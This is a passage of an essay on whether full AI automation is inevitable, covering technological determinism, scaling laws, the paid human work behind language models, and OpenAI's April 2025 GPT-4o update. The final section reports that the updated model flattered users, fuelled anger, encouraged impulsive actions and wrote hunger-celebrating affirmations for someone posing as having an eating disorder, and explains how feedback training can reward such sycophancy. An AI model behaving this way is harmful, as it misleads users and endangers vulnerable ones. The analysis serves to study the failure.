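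Nuclear weapons are also an ambiguous case. Nine countries have them, and many more could have built them. Sweden, Brazil and Taiwan gave up programmes, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. Some of the countries that abstained rely on an ally's weapons, which makes their restraint less impressive. Still, although governments didn't prevent nuclear weapons from existing, they have kept the number of nuclear powers low for eighty years. How encouraging that is for AI depends on the danger. If a single superintelligence would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, keeping the number low isn't enough. But a low number would help a great deal against the harms Hendrycks describes, which grow as AI systems spread.

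The essay's other examples of failure are the attempts of Catholic monarchs to control printing, a British ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American restrictions on encryption software in the 1990s. In each case, people outside the authority's reach could copy the technology cheaply. Smugglers carried drawings of the machines abroad, and anyone with an internet connection could download the software. A finished AI model is also a file that people can copy, so it would be hard to restrict once somebody had published or stolen it. Training a leading model would be easier to restrict, because it takes a huge data centre.

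Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that restraint is more ordinary than people in the field assumed. She named technologies with large economic value that people develop or adopt more slowly than they could, for the sake of safety. Her examples include medical research, genetics, new methods of reproduction, recreational drugs and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). She also noticed a double standard in how people who set out to build something like a god accept enormous difficulties as part of the job, but dismiss a slowdown because coordinating people seems hard.

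Her colleagues at AI Impacts have since collected cases more systematically through the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, their project to find situations in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but left it alone because of harm to others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) reports on three cases that Jeffrey Heninger studied closely: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine.

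AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering would be worth between one and ten trillion dollars a year by the middle of the century. But a country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone else, including its rivals, so this isn't the kind of advantage Barnett and colleagues have in mind. Human challenge trials are a closer example, because a company that used them to get its covid vaccine approved first could have made a fortune within months. The manufacturers relied on ordinary trials instead, though these were a fairly good substitute and took less than a year.

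People have refused many technologies, but in few if any cases did a country permanently give up a quick and overwhelming advantage over its rivals. That supports the fourth step. Drago objects that the step can't be disproved, since its defenders can say of any refused technology that the advantage must have been too small. This is a little unfair, because one can estimate an advantage before anyone knows whether people will resist the technology, as AI Impacts tries to do, and the point about cloning's slow returns doesn't depend on hindsight. But few cases pass such a test, and a rule drawn from a handful of them is a weak basis for calling anything inevitable. Most campaigners for a slowdown would also be very happy with a delay to full automation as long as the one people have imposed on cloning.

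### Dafoe's mechanism

Barnett and colleagues warn that a nation without AI would quickly fall behind, but they say little about why it could not accept being poorer. Dafoe had worked out an answer ten years earlier in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), where he tried to defend determinism, a position that scholars mostly mentioned in order to dismiss it. As a doctoral student he had wanted to explain long-run trends, and his teachers told him that no serious person was a determinist.

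Dafoe began by separating several ideas that the label "technological determinism" covers. One is technological politics, in which people build their political aims into physical things. The wide, straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Two others are Hughes's technological momentum and Winner's unintended consequences. All of these are compatible with the view that society shapes technology, and the boulevards are an example of it doing so. Dafoe was most interested in claims about patterns that persist for centuries whatever individuals intend. For example, archaeologists generally find simpler societies the deeper they dig, and buildings keep getting taller and transport faster.

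Dafoe explained such patterns with a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism. He argued that "military–economic competition" pushes people to adopt new technologies, in reply to critics of determinism who liked to say that technology creates options but forces nobody to take them. Most groups may ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. Whatever helps a society compete is therefore what survives, even if most people in most societies would have preferred something else.

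His main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa rulers, who held power for about 250 years, the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was largely lost. Historians disagree about how completely Japan gave up guns. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand that Japan open itself to trade, and promised to come back with more ships. Within fifteen years a revolution brought in a government determined to copy Western industry.

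Dafoe treats this as an example of competition removing a society's choice, and it is a good one. But Japan's refusal lasted more than two centuries, helped by the surrounding sea, which shows that refusal can work for a long time. Having steamships also did not require anyone to aim their cannon at Japan. Perry came because the American government had decided to send him, even though events looked like fate to the Japanese. Dafoe makes much the same point when he remarks that Japan's choice lasted only as long as the West chose not to force a different one on it.

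How long a country can hold out against a technology depends on how large an advantage the technology gives its rivals. Suppose two countries have equally large economies. One restricts a technology and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other adopts it and grows by 3 per cent. The 'adopter's economy will be twice the size of the other's after about 71 years. If the technology raises the adopter's growth to 12 per cent, that takes between seven and eight years. The argument that nobody can abstain from AI therefore depends on a forecast that AI will speed up growth enormously. Barnett and colleagues think this likely, but their essay's only defence of the forecast is that machines can in principle perform any task.

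Dafoe also explains that scholars of technology so often misunderstand each other because they study it at different scales. Those who follow a few engineers and customers closely, as Pinch and Bijker did with the bicycle, usually find that people could have decided otherwise. Those who compare whole civilisations usually find determinism. He compares them to scientists who study waves. One group watches the wind, another throws stones into the water, and a third insists that the height of the sea depends on the moon. All three causes are real and work at different scales, so the first two groups would be wrong to laugh at the third merely because nobody can see the moon pulling on the water.

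On this account, both sides can also be right about AI, depending on the scale of the question. It may have been inevitable that industrial societies would eventually build machines that learn. Whether a dozen companies and a few governments will build agents that replace workers in the 2030s seems to depend more on particular circumstances and decisions. Agreement is easier with so few participants, although each fears the others, as in the race between laboratories.

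The strength of competition also depends on people's institutions. Dafoe says that military competition has declined in the modern era, and that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could limit its use of AI to what is safe. Because an agreement could stop competition, competition is weak support for the claim that full automation is inevitable, though it does make such an agreement hard to reach.

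### Replacing workers or assisting them

The final step of Barnett and colleagues' argument is about the choice between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them. In their example, a person has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, but a manufacturer could build a thousand humanoid robots and have them clean a thousand rooms at once with no workers. They think the same reasoning applies to almost every job. This argument resembles Gwern's about human checks and has the same gap, since customers and lawmakers may not always prefer the cheaper option.

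Drago proposes to beat automation in the market. He notes that coal and oil once had no serious competitors as sources of power. People who worried about the climate paid for research and subsidies while wind and solar power were still too expensive, and prices fell until renewables could compete. If people can create a substitute where none existed, then the lack of one today doesn't prove that full automation is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues themselves say, in discussing nuclear power, that a society can give up a technology when it has a good alternative. This counts against their argument because whether a society has an alternative depends partly on what people paid for twenty years earlier.

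The comparison has a weakness. A kilowatt-hour from a wind turbine is as good as one from a coal plant, but an AI assistant is a different product from an AI worker, because an employer who buys the assistant still has to pay a wage. Drago expects threatened workers to pay for tools that keep them employable. Because there are far more workers than employers, he expects the companies that sell to workers to learn faster from their customers. That may be true for as long as the workers have money. Drago shares this worry and says the effort has to begin while ordinary people are still powerful consumers.

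In 2025 Drago could also argue that agents were too clumsy to replace many people, but the break-in at Hugging Face less than a year later weakened that evidence. He is not a neutral party either, because his company, Workshop Labs, is developing AI systems that each serve one individual, which is one of the alternatives he recommends.

Dafoe is more doubtful about redirecting technology in this way, because one would have to find two workable paths that the market isn't already pursuing and then foresee the consequences of each. Even the first step is so hard that anyone who could do it reliably would have an excellent business. He still supports extra spending on AI safety, which is an attempt of this kind, and thinks it should go to problems that companies won't solve in time by themselves.

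Drago thinks the job advertisement is the best evidence against inevitability, because people who really believed in inevitability would stay at home. Karl Marx and Calvin also worked for causes whose outcomes they called settled. Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to start it, and Calvin preached constantly while teaching that God had already decided who would be saved. But Barnett and colleagues say openly that work can bring full automation forward, so advertising for workers doesn't contradict their claim. If work can bring it forward, withholding work can delay it, and Drago thinks this matters because very few people can advance the most capable systems. He says Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was refused, and had to add a reported half a billion.

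The three founders, their investors and the laboratories that buy training tasks set the goal, and the engineers who answer the advertisement do the work. Employers who want cheaper labour are the most likely customers. Barnett and colleagues think everyone else will benefit too, from cures, longer lives and great wealth. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. Mechanize answers that people will live on investments, government payments and charity. That will depend on taxes and property law, which physics and engineering cannot fix in advance.

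### The route to the valley

Someone who accepts most of the argument can still object to the conclusion that the only choice left is to hurry. *Water Above the Ocean* makes this objection, although its writer calls himself a technodeterminist. He thinks, for instance, that societies which farmed with ploughs became more patriarchal than those which used hoes, because ploughing rewards physical strength. In response to the image of the stream, he points out that a great deal of the world's water is not at the bottom. Some is in lakes and clouds, and some has been frozen in glaciers for over a million years. The Amish have turned down much of modern technology and still exist, though they have a large state to protect them. He half admits this when he says that a less efficient society would once have been conquered.

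His stronger example is the end of the British Empire. He thinks Britain was bound to lose its larger colonies because it was too small to govern them for ever. But the United States won independence through war, Canada and Australia gained it slowly and peacefully, and in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. The outcome was the same in each case if we call it "independence", but few Indians would say that how it happened didn't matter.

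Some critics stress the role of individuals at decisive moments, such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of five American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, but the missiles and the warning system already existed, so his story is better evidence that people control how they use a technology than that they control which technologies they build. Other critics agree with Barnett and colleagues that automation will come, but argue that people can still choose who owns the machines. They think machines that do all the work could free everyone from drudgery or enrich a few shareholders, depending on political decisions.

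*Water Above the Ocean* does not favor the United States halting AI on its own, and it predicts that delaying self-driving cars would lead to more deaths. It still holds that people who speed up the transition are responsible for doing so, because they leave everyone else less time to prepare. Barnett and colleagues could accept this and argue that the benefits are worth the risk. Their essay discusses those benefits in one short section and spends most of the rest arguing that nobody has a choice.

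## How chips, investment and paid human work directed language models

Barnett and his co-founders used the revenue of Nvidia, whose chips train most of the leading AI models, to estimate when GPT-4 first became possible. Nvidia started in the 1990s by selling graphics chips, or GPUs, to people who wanted better-looking video games. These chips helped determine which kind of AI succeeded, although Nvidia's engineers did not have language models in mind. Investors later paid for far more chips, and companies hired people to write and rate the material models learn from.

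### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the late acceptance of neural networks, which Dafoe also pointed out. Researchers had most of the methods by 1989, more than two decades before the rest of the field took them seriously.

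The delay was largely due to the arithmetic needed to train a neural network, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with a thousand rows and a thousand columns each produces a million entries, none of which depends on another. The general-purpose processors in ordinary computers could calculate only a few entries at a time. Graphics chips could calculate thousands at once, because they have to work out the colours of many pixels together. Hooker notes that in 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

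The result that convinced the field also came in 2012. Three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a network called AlexNet on two gaming chips and entered it in a contest to name the objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. The network also needed labelled pictures to learn from, and almost 50,000 online workers had labelled photographs for ImageNet, the database behind the contest.

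Hooker thinks the lottery continues. Developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built to multiply tables of numbers. Most language models use the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017 that consists mainly of such multiplications. According to *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025), graph neural networks, which pass information only between linked items, take orders of magnitude longer than transformers to train on current hardware. A design that trains quickly then attracts better software and more money. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that this feedback can make a design's dominance look theoretically inevitable when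 it is partly due to convenience.

People's wants and decisions led from video games to chatbots, though nobody planned it. Gamers paid for the graphics chips, Nvidia released software in 2007 that let programmers use the chips for other calculations, and AI researchers adopted it.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) offers a rival explanation in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that general methods which exploit computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Deep Blue won at chess by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract.

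Sutton argues that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, although it grows enormously in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but later it stops helping or gets in the way.

Much of this is compatible with the hardware lottery. Sutton's examples show learning and search beating hand-written knowledge, but they don't show which learning method will win. A method can exploit cheap computing only if it suits the chips that manufacturers make cheaply. Beren (2023), in *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture*, disagrees with Hooker more directly. He thinks the successful methods apply principles of intelligence that brains share, which engineers have adapted to the chips they had. On this view, different chips would have led to programs that looked different but worked for the same reasons.

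To find out who is right, someone would have to give a rival design its own custom chips, years of refinement by engineers, and the same budget as the transformer. The closer the rival then came to matching the transformer, the more of the transformer's success the hardware lottery would explain. Nobody has run this experiment, and Hooker herself says it is hard to tell how an idea would have done on other hardware.

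A cheaper test is to compare designs at equal size, or for an equal number of calculations, instead of at equal cost. If a design learns more from each calculation but still costs more to train, it is losing because of the chips. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM, using models with the same number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The LSTM predicted the early words of a passage as well as the transformer did but was worse at predicting later ones, a difference that the price of chips cannot explain. However, the LSTM is only one rival, and most others have had too little investment for a fair test.

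### What a scaling law predicts

Kaplan and his colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, were mainly interested in how predictably language models improve. They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. They found that if researchers divide a computing budget in the best way between a larger model and more training, the loss follows a simple formula:

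L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here *C* is the amount of computing in petaflop-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ calculations, and *C₀* is a constant, 3.1 × 10⁸, that the researchers fitted to their measurements. For one petaflop-day the formula gives a loss of about 2.66. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, to give 2.37. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct next piece then rises from about 7 to about 9 per cent. Each further tenfold increase in computing cuts the remaining loss by 11 per cent.

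The improvement is smooth but extremely expensive. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing. If the first training run cost $1 million, the run that halved its loss would cost about $1 trillion at the same prices. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) says computer scientists would normally see such a steep rise in cost as a sign that a problem is intractable. It suggests that Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, were impressed anyway because a large company could afford to spend thousands of times more than anyone had before. The expense could still be worth it because the product might eventually replace more than half of all human labour.

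The formula predicts the loss for a given amount of computing, but executives decide how much computing to buy before training starts. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) observe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers often know their budget in advance, because they know how many chips they have and how long they want to use them. Forethought's figures imply that OpenAI used about 70 times as much computing for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and about 70 times as much again for GPT-4. The formula would have been just as accurate if the company had stopped after GPT-3 and never built GPT-4.

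### The correction of 2022

Kaplan and his colleagues also made a mistake that affected the whole industry. They advised developers with a tenfold larger budget to make the model 5.5 times larger but to train it on only 1.8 times as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Other companies built still larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

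Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. With ten times as much computing, a developer should use a model about three times as large and train it on about three times as much text. They attributed the earlier advice partly to two features of the experiments by Kaplan's team. The team had used one training schedule for every run, which made training on smaller amounts of text look less effective than it was, and most of its models were small. To test their own rule, they built Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but was trained on more than four times as much text, using the same amount of computing. On a large set of exam questions, Chinchilla got 67.6 per cent right and Gopher 60 per cent.

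They also proposed a formula that separates the effects of size and text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later corrected its constants:

L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, the second is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited text. For Gopher, the size term is about 0.05 and the text term 0.13. For Chinchilla, each is about 0.08. DeepMind had used Gopher's budget to make the model larger, although the shortage of text was adding more to its loss.

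Besiroglu and colleagues made their correction because Hoffmann's team had let its fitting program stop too early. The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones agree with the 20 that Chinchilla used. Three of the four people who found the error, Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett, later founded Mechanize. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports biases in another of the methods that Hoffmann's team used. The regularity still holds after these corrections. But for about two years companies spent large sums following one team's flawed estimate, so the size of models in that period depended partly on what people believed.

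Even the corrected ratio shows only how to get the lowest loss from a given training budget. A company with millions of users also pays each time the model answers, so it may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 2,000 per parameter. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports Hooker's later finding that this model outperforms Falcon 180B, which is over twenty times as large. Training a good large model also takes skilled staff. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, says that training involves a huge number of details, many of which practitioners know from experience but can't fully explain in theory.

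### Moore's law and the accuracy of missiles

Sutton wrote that more computing power "inevitably becomes available" because of Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. In 1975, by then at Intel, he revised the forecast to every two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* calls this prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the industry came to expect its engineers to make the breakthroughs that would keep it true.

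Chip making depends on many firms and laboratories that do not know each other's plans. A lens maker, for example, has to know how fine a pattern its customers will want to print years later. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* explains that such organisations need a common target, and that Moore's law gave them one. The industry set out this target in official roadmaps. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, the American industry association began the first roadmap in 1992, and it became an international project that ran from 1998 to 2016. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) records that hundreds of scientists and engineers worked on the American version. Mollick (2006) adds that foreign competition helped to establish the law as a fact in the industry. Intel had its own reasons to promote the law, because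 the company did well as long as its suppliers kept up.

Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* presents the opposite view, that Moore's law was "in a way" inevitable. The article argues that the pattern may come from technology itself, because costs have also fallen exponentially for solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing. It says Soviet engineers with no contact with the West would have found the same pattern, though the pace might depend on the society. The range of examples suggests that chip makers were not simply following a forecast. But the subsidies that Drago described helped make solar cells cheap. Manufacturers probably do learn from repeated production in a fairly regular way, as long as somebody pays for it.

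From the 1950s onwards, American and Soviet nuclear missiles, which had very few customers, became more and more accurate. *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1993) shows how much organised effort this took. A missile needs to be much more accurate to hit an underground missile silo than to hit a city. Laboratories that specialised in guidance, firms that wanted contracts and officers who wanted to threaten silos all pushed for accuracy. MacKenzie argues that neither a natural tendency to improve nor a simple demand from governments explains the result. Airlines used related guidance equipment but wanted different improvements. Once it was accurate enough to cross an ocean, they asked for lower cost and better reliability.

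MacKenzie has also written about self-validating beliefs, which come true because people act on them. Scaling laws partly work this way. Executives expect a larger model to be better, so they pay for one, and the result gives them a reason to pay for the next. But investors' confidence alone could not have made larger models predict text better.

### Who pays for the next step

A few boards of directors now decide how much computing power the industry puts into language models. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77 per cent from $410 billion the year before. Much of this pays for AI data centres, though the total also covers other buildings and equipment. If a company spent 77 per cent more on its largest training run at unchanged prices, the model's loss would fall by only about 3 per cent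 under Kaplan's formula.

Companies have reasons to pay for such small improvements. The same chips also serve customers, and Forethought suggests that financial returns may grow much faster than the technical measures. A slightly better model might finish a job that the previous one left half done. Researchers also produced a large part of the progress by finding better methods. Forethought cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that the computing used for leading models grew fourfold a year, while better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together these amount to a twelvefold increase in effective computing each year.

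Dubach, who follows this spending for his own investments, estimates that the industry has bet more than a trillion dollars on scaling. Hooker now argues that scaling is slowly dying, and Dubach thinks she has either seen something important early or is about to be "very publicly wrong". One way to test her hardware lottery theory would be for investors who agree with her to move their money to other designs.

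### Writers, raters and experts

People also wrote the text that the models were trained on. Kaplan's team used 20.3 million documents containing about 16 billion words. The team collected them from links posted on the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users' votes, a rough sign that people found the page interesting or useful. The writers, the people who posted the links and the voters all helped to shape the models without knowing it. Few writers have been paid. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, but that settlement concerned pirated copies, and the judge had already ruled that training a model on books the company had bought was lawful.

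This dependence on text complicates Sutton's lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge.

Training with human feedback added paid work to the unpaid work behind language models. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described hiring about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank a model's answers. The raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. The contractors' work thus did more to make the answers useful than a hundredfold increase in size. OpenAI wrote the contractors' instructions, so the ratings reflected the company's goals as well as the raters' own judgement.

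Pay for this work varies widely. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, through a contractor, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. As models improved, laboratories needed people who could recognise a bad legal argument or a wrong diagnosis. Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors, bankers and other professionals to do this, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors, who earned over $85 an hour on average and more than $1.5 million a day between them. That works out to little more than half an hour of work per contractor per day, so for most of them this must be occasional work. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, another supplier of such data.

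Experts now also build training environments, like those Mechanize sells. An environment might contain a copy of an accounting program, a set of invoices, an instruction to find the errors, and a checklist for grading the result. Whoever writes the checklist decides what counts as success in the agent's training. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, and Mechanize was offering engineers salaries of $500,000 to build them. Laboratories also use ratings from ordinary users and have AI systems write or grade some tasks, but they still pay for human expertise on a large scale.

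*Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025) places AI in a history of automation that goes back to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers. Babbage had learned of a French project in which Gaspard de Prony divided the calculation of mathematical tables into simple steps for many workers. He saw that once managers have divided a job into steps, they can calculate what each step costs and design a machine to do it. An expert who turns a profession into graded exercises for a language model does something similar. The comparison is less exact for the finished model, because it may find its own way to pass the exercises.

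### Incentives to replace workers

When machine learning researchers state their aims, they rarely mention the people who will use their work or lose their jobs to it. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, and recorded what each presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers, and efficiency and novelty were also very common. Only 15 per cent connected the project to a social need, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm. The share of papers with authors from companies rose from 24 to 55 per cent over the decade. The papers are older than ChatGPT, and a researcher can care about people without mentioning it in a technical paper. But the aims researchers choose to mention are good evidence of what they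 think reviewers will reward.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Daron Acemoglu argue that economic incentives push AI towards replacing workers rather than assisting them. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson blames the long-standing ambition to build machines that match people. Workers are easier to dismiss when a machine can imitate them, but they keep bargaining power when it extends their abilities. He also thinks imitating people is too modest a goal. Automating every job in ancient Greece, for example, would have given the Greeks plenty of free pottery and tunics but no vaccines or jet engines.

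*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent and equipment and software at about 5 per cent. If a worker would do a job for $100 and software for the same job costs $110, those taxes raise the employer's cost to $125 for the worker and $115.50 for the software. The employer then buys the software, although it uses more resources. Pasquinelli, who comes from a Marxist tradition, makes the related claim that employers automate where wages are high and workers resist most strongly.

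Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reply in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating one person's task can assist another person. London taxi drivers used to spend years memorising the streets. Navigation software automated that skill, so many people who had never learned it could earn money by driving. A developer who aimed only to assist existing experts might never have written the software.

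This is a good objection to judging a technology by whether it imitates a human skill. It also shows that the judgment depends heavily on whose wants one counts, since the new drivers and their passengers gained while the experienced drivers lost the advantage they had worked for. It doesn't answer Acemoglu's point about taxes, because in the $110 software example the employer replaces the worker even though nobody else becomes more productive. Congress set those tax rates and could change them.

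## GPT-4o and the wants of its users

London's new and experienced drivers had opposing interests in navigation software, but even a single chatbot user can have conflicting wants. Someone who asks whether she was wrong to shout at her sister may want an honest opinion and also want to hear that she did nothing wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and found that it had trained the model to reassure people too much.

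### From ratings to habits

Preferences enter a chatbot mainly through human feedback training. In the standard version, the language model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person, often a paid rater, picks the better one. Engineers then train a second model, called the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and a formula converts the scores of answers A and B into the probability that a person would prefer A:

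P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent probability of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73 per cent. A training program adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then grade far more answers than anyone could pay people to read.

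In the final step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Engineers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that the program maximises the average of

r − β log(p / p₀)

where *p* is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, *p₀* is the probability that it gave before this training, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model may drift towards strange texts that the reward model scores highly but no person would like.

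What people want can change at each step. Raters judge an answer as they read it, before anybody follows the advice. The reward model learns what raters tend to choose, including their weaknesses, and the final step can exaggerate a small preference. In theory, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one, and raters choose the flattering answer 55 per cent of the time. The flattering answer then scores 0.2 points higher. If *β* is 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the trained model flatters 88 per cent of the time. Real training seldom reaches this exact result, but it pushes in the same direction.

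Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to make answers look better without improving them.

### The update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday its staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every user's request. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

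OpenAI admitted that, besides complimenting users, the model had fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, which it credits to Bloomberg, in which somebody posed as a person with an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT wrote them.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, appeared on 29 April and blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account followed on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure, for instance, whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

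A weighted average shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 80 per cent and the ratings 20 per cent, the frank answer wins by 0.4 points. If the weights are 60 and 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points. OpenAI has not published its weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much users' ratings contributed. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought it risky to include such ratings at all because nobody understands all the ways they can go wrong.

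One difficulty is that neither a thumbs rating nor a user's next reply is good evidence of what the user thought of an answer. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examined roughly 60,000 rated answers to which the user had then replied. Users had given a thumbs-up to 86 per cent of them. After a thumbs-down, the software that classified the replies was about as likely to label the user satisfied as dissatisfied. The software agreed only slightly with human judges, but the judges also agreed only slightly with each other.

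OpenAI's staff had a chance to stop the update. Before a release, the company gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The people who tried this version seemed to like it, and the automatic tests looked good, although none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that it launched the model anyway because of the positive signals from users.

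People at OpenAI chose the signals, set their weights and decided to launch. But they did not intend the model to flatter users, and the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. A measurement of what users liked outweighed that written goal. Afterwards the company promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

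### The model that people wanted back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that users would no longer have to pick a model for each task (*ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*). The company had some reason to think people would welcome this. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the old menu was notoriously confusing and that many people had stayed with the default, GPT-4o. But usage figures cannot distinguish people who loved GPT-4o from people who had never opened the menu.

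Users who loved GPT-4o protested at once. Willison quotes one who relied on it for creative work, role play and "emotional nuance", and did not need a professional coding model. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, another user wrote on Reddit that it had helped them through anxiety and depression, and the post received 10,000 upvotes.

Sam Altman announced on 8 August that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. It first reappeared behind a "legacy models" setting, and by 12 August it was back in the ordinary menu for all paying users. Free users did not get it back. Altman conceded that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways", as Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports. OpenAI also planned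 a warmer GPT-5 that would be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4o Back For Paid ChatGPT Users*. So some users wanted a manner that the company believed most others disliked.

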